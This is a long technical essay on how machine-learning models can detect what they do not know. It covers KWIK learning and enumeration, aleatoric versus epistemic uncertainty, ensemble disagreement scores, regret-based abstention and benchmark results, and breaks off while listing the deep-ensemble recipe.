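# Ensemble Disagreement and Bayesian Deep Learning as Ways for a Model to Know What It Knows

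## What it means for a learner to know what it knows

A machine-learning model normally returns an answer for every input, even when its training examples have no bearing on that input. A learner that "knows what it knows" answers only when its data settle the answer. Otherwise it abstains and, where possible, asks a person for the correct label. Theorists write an abstention as ⊥. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalizes this idea as the KWIK model of learning, in which a successful learner makes no serious errors and abstains only a limited number of times.

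Some algorithms meet this standard efficiently for simple kinds of rules. For neural networks, practitioners only imitate it. They train several networks separately and compare their predictions (a deep ensemble), run one network many times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or estimate a probability distribution over the network's weights (a Bayesian neural network). In each case, when plausible models disagree about an input, the data probably don't determine the answer.

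*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) tells a story that shows what can go wrong without such a signal. In the story, the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little training data that the researchers grew suspicious. They went through the photographs and found that the Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

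The tank story is a parable and probably never happened. Taylor and colleagues took it from a 1992 essay by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend" and whose version has woods with and without tanks in them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects dozens of tellings, finds the version about telling Soviet tanks from American ones in a programming tutorial from 2000. The story most likely began with a remark Edward Fredkin made from the audience at a talk in Los Angeles. In a message reproduced in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, Fredkin remembered the talk, some fifty years earlier, as being about a network that could detect tanks in a picture of a field. He had suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Taylor and colleagues do have a similar first-hand case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich,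 whose laboratory trained a classifier to recognise types of bugs on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate because it could use the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied from day to day, and the laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days.

What matters in the parable is the data. Two rules fit the training photographs perfectly, and they part ways only on photographs that nobody took:

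| Photograph | In the training set? | Label by tank type | Label by brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | yes | Soviet | Soviet |
| US tank, cloud | yes | US | US |
| US tank, sun | no | US | Soviet |
| Soviet tank, cloud | no | Soviet | US |

Taylor and colleagues call this inductive ambiguity, meaning that the training data leave the classification of a new input heavily under-determined. Fitting the same photographs better would not help, since both rules already fit them without error, and neither would adding ten thousand more photographs from the same two days. Such ambiguity can also arise without careless photography. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute behind the agenda, gives the example of a cat detector trained on images of house cats and dogs. Nothing in those images implies that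 a wild cat is a cat, though this is obvious to a person. The aim is a classifier that detects such gaps and asks the user about them only when necessary, because a classifier that asks about every picture is useless.

### The KWIK protocol

KWIK learning makes that aim exact. A hypothesis is a rule from inputs to outputs, and the hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules that the learner considers possible. The learner and its environment both know H and two tolerances, ε and δ. Before the run begins, the environment picks a true rule h* from H and keeps it hidden. The assumption that the true rule is in H is called realizability. Each round then goes as follows.

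1. The environment presents an input x. It may choose x adversarially, with full freedom to look for the learner's weak spots.
2. The learner returns either a value ŷ or ⊥.
3. A value has to be accurate: |ŷ − y| ≤ ε, where y = h*(x). A single answer outside that margin makes the entire run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
4. After ⊥, the learner observes the output. Without noise it sees y itself. With noise it sees something weaker, for example one flip of a coin that lands heads with probability y.

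The number of ⊥s over the whole run must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), ideally one that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. KWIK requires a learner to meet this bound and also be accurate, so it can't always abstain to avoid errors or always guess to avoid abstaining.

KWIK differs from most learning theory in allowing an adversary to choose the inputs. In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner gets a batch of labelled examples and must then do well on new inputs from the same fixed distribution. Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model of 1987 drops the fixed distribution and requires an answer every time. It limits the total number of mistakes, but the last of them may come at any point. KWIK combines Littlestone's adversarial inputs with a ban on mistakes, which is possible because the learner may abstain.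 Li and colleagues wanted this for agents that explore, whose own behaviour determines which inputs they meet next. Taylor and colleagues imagine an adversary in the tank story too, with the Soviets disguising their tanks as American ones once they learn that the classifier is in use.

An example from Li and colleagues shows that such a learner does more than flag unfamiliar inputs. An agent repeatedly crosses a network of roads. Each stretch of road has a known vector of three features, and its cost is the dot product of that vector with a fixed, unknown weight vector w. On its first trip, along the middle route, the agent learns that [1,1,1] costs 3 and [1,0,0] costs 1. Ordinary regression might produce w = [1,1,1], which fits both observations. With those weights, the estimated cost is 14 for the top route and 13 for the middle one, so the agent always takes the middle route, although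 the top route actually costs 12.

A KWIK learner asks about an unseen stretch only when its observations leave the cost ambiguous. The vector [0,1,1] is new, but it equals [1,1,1] − [1,0,0], so it must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever w is, and the learner can answer. The vector [0,0,1] is also new, but no combination of the observed vectors produces it, so its cost could be anything and the learner returns ⊥.

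### The enumeration algorithm

For a finite hypothesis class and observations without noise, one algorithm meets the KWIK standard in a few lines. Li and colleagues call it enumeration. The learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that agrees with all the labels so far, the version space V, which at the start is the whole of H. For each input x:

- It computes h(x) for every h in V.
- If all the values coincide, it returns that value.
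- If at least two differ, it returns ⊥, receives the true label y, and deletes every h with h(x) ≠ y.

Such a learner never errs and abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The true rule h* gives the true label on every input, so the learner never deletes it from V, the set of surviving hypotheses. When all of V agrees on a value, that value is correct because h* is in V. The learner abstains only when two hypotheses in V give different values. At most one of those values can equal the true label y, so each abstention deletes at least one hypothesis. After k abstentions, V has at most |H| − k members. Since V always contains h*, |H| − k ≥ 1, and so k ≤ |H| − 1.

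This argument doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing them. The first half does depend on realizability, because if h* is not in H, the hypotheses in V can all agree on a wrong answer. If V becomes empty, the learner discovers that h* is not in H, but it may give wrong answers long before that.

In the tank example, suppose H contains two hypotheses, "label by tank type" and "label by brightness". Both give "Soviet" for a Soviet tank in sun and "US" for a US tank under cloud, so the learner labels such pictures correctly, but they never rule out either hypothesis. For a US tank in sun, the type rule gives "US" and the brightness rule gives "Soviet", so the learner returns ⊥. A person then labels the picture "US", which eliminates the brightness rule. That was the one abstention that |H| − 1 = 1 allows. The learner will now answer for every picture,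 including a Soviet tank under cloud, which it has never seen. If H had contained only the brightness rule, the same learner would have labelled the US tank in sun "Soviet" without abstaining.

Adding hypotheses can increase the number of questions the learner has to ask. Suppose H also contains the rule "Soviet only if the tank is Soviet *and* the sun is out". This rule also fits the training data and correctly classifies the bright US tank. But it disagrees with the type rule about Soviet tanks under cloud, so the learner has to ask a second question.

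A well-chosen hypothesis class reduces the number of outcomes a learner must be shown. In another example from Li and colleagues, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One of n patrons always starts a fight when present, unless another particular patron is there to prevent it. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible crowds, and a learner that memorised outcomes might have to be shown the outcome for each. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner using enumeration must be shown at most 89 outcomes.

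Some classes reach this bound. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, considers rules that label exactly one n-bit string positive and all others negative. A learner that may err once answers "negative" until it is wrong. A KWIK learner has to abstain on each new string until the positive one appears, up to 2ⁿ − 1 times. The paper also shows how much allowing one error reduces abstentions for finite classes in general, in a variant where the learner sees the true label every round. The learner abstains when the minority of the version space contains at least √|H| hypotheses, and otherwise predicts with the majority. Each abstention removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there can be at most √|H| abstentions before the first error. That error leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and the learner then switches to ordinary enumeration. The total is at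 most 2√|H| abstentions, which a refinement lowers to about √(2|H|). For a million hypotheses, the refined bound is roughly 1,400 abstentions, compared with 999,999 when no error is allowed.

Much recent theory keeps this machinery and likewise allows errors. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), the learner either abstains or makes a prediction that is certain to shrink the version space meaningfully if it is wrong.

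### Lack of knowledge and randomness

Enumeration as described assumes that every input has one right label, so any doubt comes from not knowing which rule is true. Real outcomes often are random, and a learner then has two reasons to be unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could fix. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on whether the coin will land heads or tails and on whether the word means head or tail, but a dictionary can settle only the meaning of the word.

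Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to ask. Li and colleagues' learner for a biased coin illustrates this. It must state the probability of heads to within ε, and it abstains until it has seen (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) flips, which is 185 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. After that it always answers, perhaps with "0.5", even though each new flip is as unpredictable as the first.

A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of completely unknown bias. Averaged over every bias the unknown coin might have, its probability of heads is one half, the same as for the fair coin. The two differ only before averaging, when the plausible hypotheses all give 0.5 for the fair coin but range from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. This is the basic reason for looking at disagreement among hypotheses rather than at the probability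 a model outputs.

Some researchers question the clean division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms in different ways, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the boundary depends on the set-up, since one additional measurement can turn apparent randomness into something learnable. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the description of epistemic uncertainty as what "more data could remove". Young's example has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair bit J. At input 0 the labels are coin flips independent of J; at input 1 the label is J. If all the training data come from input 0, the uncertainty about the label at input 1 stays at exactly one bit for any sample size, although a single labelled example at input 1 would remove it. None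 of this uncertainty is aleatoric, since anyone who knew J would know the label.

The tank example has the same structure. Another thousand photographs from the same two days would not resolve the ambiguity, but one bright photograph of a US tank would. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from a different source would reduce. There are also cases in between. If a small share η of the training data comes from the informative source, the number of examples needed grows like 1/η. The standard definition therefore still holds if "more data" includes kinds of data the learner has not yet received. This is why it matters that a KWIK learner asks about the exact input it cannot yet predict.

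### Averages in place of guarantees

Researchers who work on neural networks usually measure averages and seldom guarantee anything about individual answers. In the usual notation, also used in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), a selective predictor consists of a predictor f and a selection function s. It returns f(x) when s(x) = 1 and ⊥ when s(x) = 0.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, P[s(X) = 1]. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1]. If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 images and gets 16 of those 800 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. Under the KWIK standard for noise-free labels, the run would have failed at the first of those 16 errors.

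A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An extreme case is out-of-distribution input, which comes from an entirely different source and often belongs to none of the classes the model can predict.

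All of these quantities except shift itself depend on which inputs the model receives, so good values may not hold after a shift. On photographs from the original two days, the brightness network could be certain of every answer and right every time, which would make it perfectly calibrated, with full coverage and no risk. On photographs of US tanks in sunshine, it would be just as certain and always wrong.

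### Why researchers turned to neural substitutes

KWIK's guarantee is strong, but Taylor and colleagues explained in 2016 that nobody could apply it to neural networks because efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules in few dimensions. *Reliable prediction*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the feasible case with a panel of a hundred experts. The learner answers when the predictions of all the experts with a good record so far are within ε of one another, and otherwise asks for the answer. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 32,000,000 possible settings, which is too many for any learner to poll as experts.

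A more flexible class of hypotheses creates a further difficulty, even with unlimited computing power, because the hypotheses that fit the data agree on fewer new inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a learner that has seen a few points inside an unknown rectangle, which belong to one class, and a few outside it, which belong to another. If the learner considers only rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, all those that fit the data agree on two of three new points. If it also considers tilted rectangles, those that fit agree on none of the three. For almost any new input, a class as rich as that of neural networks contains some rule that fits the data but disagrees with the others, so a learner that answered only when all of them agreed would hardly ever answer. It therefore needs some way to give far-fetched hypotheses less weight.

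Bayesian methods do this by starting from a probability distribution over a model's parameters and updating it on the data. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives most weight to settings that were plausible beforehand and explain the data well. In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues named Bayesian neural networks as one candidate for detecting inductive ambiguity. They gave the example of a model with a variable L for how much light levels matter when classifying a tank. If the training photographs give no information about L, its posterior stays broad, and the model becomes especially uncertain about pictures whose label depends on L. They added that having the right variables and tracking the distribution efficiently are "quite difficult in practice".

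Their other candidate was dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network. Ordinary networks are known to be overconfident, and the agenda credited Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani with progress on that problem. They had shown that dropout can be interpreted as an approximation to certain Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A year later, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) still lists among the methods for deciding when a classifier should answer.

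Each of these methods tests for agreement, as KWIK does, but among fewer hypotheses. Enumeration compares the predictions of every hypothesis that fits the data, while these methods compare those of a handful of trained networks, or a few dozen random variants of one. These few are not a neutral sample, because they depend on the training procedure. If brightness is the easiest rule to learn, five separately trained networks may all learn it and confidently agree that the bright US tank is "Soviet". The methods therefore depend on whether disagreement among a few trained networks can stand in for disagreement among all the hypotheses that fit the data.

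## How disagreement between models becomes a decision to abstain

An ensemble returns several predictions for each input, and so does a Bayesian network that draws several settings of its weights. A score condenses these predictions into one number, and the model abstains, returning ⊥, when that number exceeds a threshold. The score is computed the same way whichever method produced the predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the method and the score as separate choices, and any method that yields several predictions can be used with any score computed from them.

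### Entropy, mutual information and variance

Suppose an ensemble has M members, and member m gives class y the probability p_m(y). The ensemble's own prediction is the average, p̄(y) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y). Most scores build on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures in bits how undecided a distribution is. With two classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when each class has half. Three scores are common:

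- Entropy of the mean prediction: H(p̄)
- Mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)
- Variance, here for the probability of one of two classes: (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

The entropy of the members' mean prediction measures total uncertainty. Their average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and subtracting it from the total leaves the epistemic part, which exists only because the members differ. In regression, each member predicts a number and often a noise variance. The variance of the predicted numbers is the epistemic score, and the average predicted noise variance is the aleatoric score.

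Take four networks that sort tank photographs into "Soviet" and "US". The table gives their probabilities for "Soviet" on three photographs.

| Photograph | Members' probabilities | Entropy of the mean | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too blurred to tell | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| US tank in sun, networks split | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
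| US tank in sun, networks unanimous | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both the blurred photograph and the split networks, so its entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Mutual information distinguishes them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. On the blurred photograph, each network is undecided, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. The split networks are each almost certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the two that learned to recognise tanks and the two that learned to recognise sunshine.

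Gillis and Trappenberg call this division into aleatoric and epistemic parts a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. If a larger network could detect the turret's shape in the blurred photograph, it would reduce uncertainty that the formula counts as noise.

### What spread leaves out

Unanimous networks are dangerous when they share a mistake. If all four have learned to classify tanks by brightness, they may all give "Soviet" a probability of 0.99 when the tank is American. Every disagreement score is then zero, and the entropy of the mean prediction is only 0.08 bits. No other formula applied to these four probabilities would reveal the error, because the networks would return the same probabilities for a Soviet tank in sun, which they classify correctly.

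Regret measures the hidden error as a predictor's excess error over the best possible predictor on the same input. Under log loss, a prediction's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct class. The unanimous ensemble gave that class probability 0.01, so its loss is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.64 bits. A predictor that gave the correct class probability 1 would have zero loss, so the ensemble's regret is 6.64 bits, while its mutual information is 0.

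The classical decomposition of squared error explains the gap. Let f(x) be the true average outcome at input x and σ²(x) the variance of the noise around it. Let f̂(x) be the prediction of a trained model, and f̄(x) the average of that prediction over all the training sets and random starts that the model might have had. Then

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²].

Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance, and the spread among models can only estimate the variance. If the true value is 10 and four networks predict 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, their variance is only 0.005, but their average is 7, which has a squared error of 9.

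Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual methods capture none of the bias and only part of the variance. A trained model would vary with different training data, and also with a different random start or order of examples. The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their spread reflects the randomness of training but not how much the predictions would have changed with another sample from the same source.

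Jiménez and colleagues measured both omissions on a problem whose answer they knew. The outcome follows sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise with variance x⁴. For small x the curve swings rapidly with hardly any noise, and for large x it bends gently with heavy noise. A ten-member ensemble smoothed over the rapid swings, and because its members agreed on the wrong curve there, the epistemic estimate stayed low. The networks also predicted a noise level, which was too high in the region where there was almost no noise. This happened because the training loss pushes the predicted noise variance towards σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))², the true noise variance plus the network's squared error, so systematic error ends up in the aleatoric estimate.

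To get a reference value for the variance, they drew 20 fresh training sets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training points, the predictions of these 200 networks had an average variance of 0.041. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.007 and Monte Carlo dropout's was 0.009. With 500 points, the reference fell to 0.013, and the two estimates were 0.004 and 0.008. Training each ensemble member on a different resample of the data did not raise the ensemble's estimate with 100 points, which was 0.006.

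Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. This advice fits ensembles and dropout better than some other methods they tried. With 100 data points, a Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network, gave a variance of 4.211, about a hundred times the reference value. They attribute such high values to a failure to learn the curve.

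Under realizability, enumeration always includes the true rule, so the rules it considers cannot all make the same mistake. The trained networks in an ensemble may all do so, and only measurement can show how often this happens.

### When abstaining costs less than answering

Deciding when to abstain requires a threshold as well as a score. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, derive both from a single trade-off. In their set-up, the true parameter θ comes from a known prior, and the training data D and a new case (x, y) come from the distribution that θ describes. The predictor receives D and x. If it answers ŷ, its penalty is the regret ℓ(ŷ, y) − ℓ(h(x, θ), y), where ℓ is the loss and h(x, θ) is the best prediction given θ. If it abstains, its penalty is a constant c.

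Their theorem identifies the predictor with the lowest expected cost. This predictor computes the expected regret E(x, D) under the posterior, gives the ordinary Bayesian prediction when E(x, D) ≤ c, and abstains otherwise.

The proof is short. The term ℓ(h(x, θ), y) does not depend on the predictor's answer, so the best answer is the one with the smallest expected loss under the posterior. For a given x and D, the average penalty is E(x, D) if the predictor gives that answer and c if it abstains. Choosing the option with the smaller penalty for every x and D also minimises the overall average.

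The result gives the disagreement scores a meaning they did not have as mere measures of spread. For an exact Bayesian posterior, the expected regret is

- the mutual information between label and parameters, if ℓ is log loss;
- the variance of the members' predicted means, if ℓ is squared error;
- the average of the members' highest class probabilities minus the highest class probability of the mean prediction, if ℓ is 0/1 loss.

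If the four tank networks were fair draws from a correct posterior, the split ensemble's 0.92 bits would be the expected extra log loss from predicting 0.5 without knowing which pair of networks is right. Under 0/1 loss, the same ensemble has an expected regret of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. Suppose asking a person adds a loss of c = 0.1, a tenth of the loss from an error. The model then abstains on the split photograph and answers on the other two.

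Answering on the blurred photograph carries zero regret, even though the model will be wrong half the time, because nobody could do better from that picture. An older rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, compares the penalty for abstaining with the total expected loss. That loss is 0.5 for the blurred picture, and under Chow's rule the model abstains. Which rule is right depends on whether a person can correct the model's guess. Someone who knows where the photograph was taken can correct a guess about a blurred tank, but nobody can correct a guess about the next toss of a fair coin.

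Whether disagreement is a reason to abstain also depends on the loss. Suppose four ensemble members give one class the probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Their mutual information is 0.14 bits, but their expected regret under 0/1 loss is zero because all four pick the same class. Their disagreement is therefore a reason to abstain if the model has to state a good probability, but not if it only has to name the class.

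Franc and Paplham tested their predictor on simulated cubic curves, where they could compute the posterior exactly. On average over 3,000 runs, abstaining by expected regret left less regret among the answers than abstaining by total uncertainty, at every training-set size. With few examples the two rules performed almost identically, because ignorance made up most of the total uncertainty. They leave real networks, whose posteriors nobody can compute exactly, to future work.

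Even with a perfect posterior, optimality on average is a much weaker requirement than KWIK's. Suppose the posterior gives the rule "label by tank type" a probability of 0.99 and "label by brightness" 0.01, and the next photograph shows a US tank in sun. Answering "US" has an expected regret of 0.01. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, the optimal predictor answers, whereas an enumeration learner abstains and receives the label.

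Suppose brightness is the true rule. The optimal predictor is then wrong about this photograph. It receives no label when it answers, so it will be just as wrong about the next such photograph, and an adversary could send it only photographs like these. Franc and Paplham's theorem allows this because, over many problems drawn from the prior, such cases are rare enough that the benefit of asking fewer questions outweighs the errors. KWIK's bound has to hold for every rule in the hypothesis class, not just on average across them. Its failure probability covers only bad luck in noisy observations and in the learner's own random choices.

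### Weighing noise against ignorance

Chow's rule and the regret rule look like rivals, but they are the two ends of one family. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider a model that has to answer as many inputs as possible within two budgets. One budget limits the selective risk, and the other limits the average regret on the answered inputs. They prove that the best policy abstains when

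(1 − λ) A(x) + λ E(x)

exceeds a threshold, with λ between ½ and 1. Here A(x) is the true aleatoric uncertainty, meaning the loss that even the best possible predictor would suffer at x, and E(x) is the model's actual regret there.

λ lies between ½ and 1 because of how an answer counts against the risk and regret budgets. Let a be the weight on risk and b the weight on regret. The risk of answering at x is A(x) + E(x) and the regret is E(x), so their weighted sum is a(A + E) + bE, which equals aA + (a + b)E. Rescaling the coefficients of A and E to sum to one gives E the weight λ = (a + b)/(2a + b). If only risk matters, b is zero, λ is ½ and the score is proportional to total uncertainty. If only regret matters, a is zero, λ is 1 and noise drops out. Epistemic uncertainty never gets the smaller weight because it counts against both budgets, while noise counts only against the risk budget.

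Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two pictures. People split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the first, and the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. Under log loss, A is 1 bit and E is 0. The second picture is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.86 bits. With λ = ½, the model should abstain on the first picture before the second. Once λ passes about 0.54, the order reverses.

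The theorem concerns the true A and E, which a model in use does not have, and E includes bias, which spread does not measure. Weighting a method's estimates of A and E in the same way helps much less. For each of fourteen methods, Paplhám and colleagues used the test answers to choose the best weighting of its two estimates, then measured how far the result fell short of the optimal trade-offs. They focused on two image collections in which risk and regret ranked the images quite differently, so a weighted sum could help. Compared with the best single score, the best weighting typically reduced the shortfall by only 4% on one collection and 9% on the other.

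### A test against real regret

Ordinary datasets have one label per image, which does not show how much of a model's error was avoidable. Researchers have therefore judged epistemic scores by other tasks, commonly out-of-distribution detection, in which a good score is higher on images from a different source than on images like the training data. Paplhám and colleagues asked whether methods that do well on this task also detect regret well.

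They used datasets in which many people had labelled the same picture, and treated the spread of human answers as the true distribution. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs in ten everyday classes. Eight collections from the DCIC suite cover subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscope images, and APPA-REAL has guesses of people's ages from their faces. If p is the distribution of human labels for an image and q is the model's prediction, the regret under log loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

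The fourteen methods included deep ensembles, two versions of Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation and several single networks with built-in uncertainty. On CIFAR-10H, all fourteen used the same type of network, trained on 45,000 images with one label each and repeated with three random seeds. For each method, the researchers ordered the test images by the method's epistemic score and measured the average regret among the answered images at every level of coverage. They rescaled the result so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. Then they ranked the methods on this task and on the usual ones, and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

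| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and out-of-distribution detection, similar foreign images | 0.18 | no such set | 0.64 |
| Regret and out-of-distribution detection, very different images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective risk | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. On CIFAR-10H, then, a method's rank in out-of-distribution detection did not usefully predict its rank in finding regret. Chance differences between training runs do not explain this, since the regret rankings from two seeds correlated at 0.93. The faces are a partial exception, with a moderate correlation for similar foreign images (drawings, dolls and animals).

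On CIFAR-10H, the ranks of individual methods differed considerably between the two tasks. The deep ensemble ranked first at detecting similar foreign images and eighth at ordering images by its own regret. SWAG, which draws networks from a Gaussian fitted to the late stages of training, ranked eleventh and second. Evidential networks, which output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass, ranked fifth and first. But the rescaled measure used for the regret ranking reflects only the order of the images, not the total regret remaining among a method's answers. Evidential networks had the most remaining regret of the fourteen methods, while the deep ensemble had the third least and was the most accurate. A user choosing a whole system would probably prefer the ensemble.

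The mismatch has a theoretical reason. The best possible score for out-of-distribution detection is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which compares how likely an input is under the foreign source and under the training source. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the model's predictions. A photograph of a Soviet tank taken through a green filter is unlike anything in the training set, yet the network may classify it correctly. Conversely, a photograph of a US tank in sun can closely resemble the training photographs, and every member may still misclassify it. Good out-of-distribution detection is therefore evidence that a method recognises foreign inputs, but only weak evidence that it will abstain when it is about to make an avoidable mistake.

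Active learning, in which the model chooses which examples people should label next, turned out to be another distinct task. On the DCIC collections, Paplhám and colleagues had models select the images with the highest true regret, which can't be known in practice. This did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. A label's value depends on how much it improves predictions on other images, and an image the model badly misjudges may be unlike any other it will be given.

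The close agreement between regret and selective risk should be treated with some caution. On CIFAR-10H, the images with the highest total error were nearly always those with the highest regret, so the same ranking worked for both tasks. But on one of the tree collections, with networks trained on the full distribution of human labels, the rankings by risk and regret correlated at only 0.25. Human labels are also an imperfect substitute for the truth, and the study used only one network architecture for each dataset.

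### Whether to use entropy or disagreement

Mutual information removes each member's own uncertainty from the score. This suits a model that should request only labels it can learn from, but it discards useful information when the aim is to catch errors. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) simulates this second case, with the example of a newsroom that screens videos with several deepfake detectors and has staff to check only a tenth of them. The ensemble's verdicts stay fixed, and a score decides which tenth the staff see. The result is the share of the ensemble's errors that fall in that tenth.

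In the simulation, each detector m produces a number a_m = yμ + u + ε_m, and a higher number makes class +1 more probable. The true label y is +1 or −1, and μ is the strength of the signal. The other two terms are Gaussian: u is an ambiguity in the video that affects every detector equally, and ε_m is the detector's own noise. In 40% of cases the video belongs to a shifted regime, where the detectors' own noise is one to six times its usual size. Bernardino and Aparicio ran 40 combinations of noise ratio and ensemble size, with 3 to 50 members per ensemble, and repeated each combination 200 times.

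Ranking by disagreement caught fewer errors than ranking by the entropy of the mean prediction in all 40 combinations, by between 13 and 65 percentage points. Changing the signal and noise levels did not reverse the result, although the smallest gap fell to 11.8 points. Adding members widened the gap, which grew from 13 points with 3 members to 57 with 50 when the difference in noise was largest.

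The model's structure suggests why. As members are added, their individual noise averages out, and more of the remaining errors come from u. Because u moves all the members together, it creates little disagreement, but it does affect entropy, which is high whenever the average prediction is close to one half. Disagreement also rises when members scatter around a confident and usually correct average, which fills the queue with videos that did not need checking. For a slightly simpler classifier, which averages the detectors' raw numbers instead of their probabilities, Bernardino and Aparicio proved that the extra information the members' spread gives about errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/M. Other scores that used the spread did little better than entropy, with the best gaining at most 3.7 points.

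These results assume the Gaussian model, with equally common classes and detectors whose individual noise is independent within each regime. Bernardino and Aparicio did not test any trained detectors. Real networks may share systematic errors that leave their average confident and wrong, as with the unanimous tank classifiers, and entropy would not reveal those errors either.

The benchmark of Paplhám and colleagues shows the same pattern on trained networks, with a smaller gap. On CIFAR-10H under log loss, total uncertainty ordered the images by risk at least as well as the epistemic score for all fourteen methods. For the deep ensemble, the distance from a perfect ordering was 0.461 with total uncertainty and 0.495 with the epistemic score, on a scale where 1 is random. Total uncertainty was also at least as good for finding regret, with 0.450 against 0.478 for the ensemble, although theory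 recommends the epistemic part alone for this task. The theory assumes the true components are available, but the members' average entropy probably contains some of the avoidable error that their disagreement leaves out.

The gap widened when the loss counted only wrong class labels. For Monte Carlo dropout with a tenth of the units switched off, ranking images by the epistemic score predicted their order of risk little better than chance (0.922), while ranking them by total uncertainty from the same network did much better (0.336). Under this loss, the epistemic score is zero whenever all the members choose the same class, so most images are tied, and the benchmark orders ties at random.

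## Deep ensembles and why their members disagree

The simplest way to get several predictions for one input is to train the same network several times and keep every copy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which are harder to build and slower to train. A decade later, Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning.

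### The algorithm

For classification, the recipe is as follows.

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability for each class, and train it with a proper scoring rule. This is a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Log loss qualifies, and so does the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.
2. Draw M separate sets of random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
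3. Train each network on the entire training set, in its own random order and independently of the others.
4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their probabilities with equal weights.

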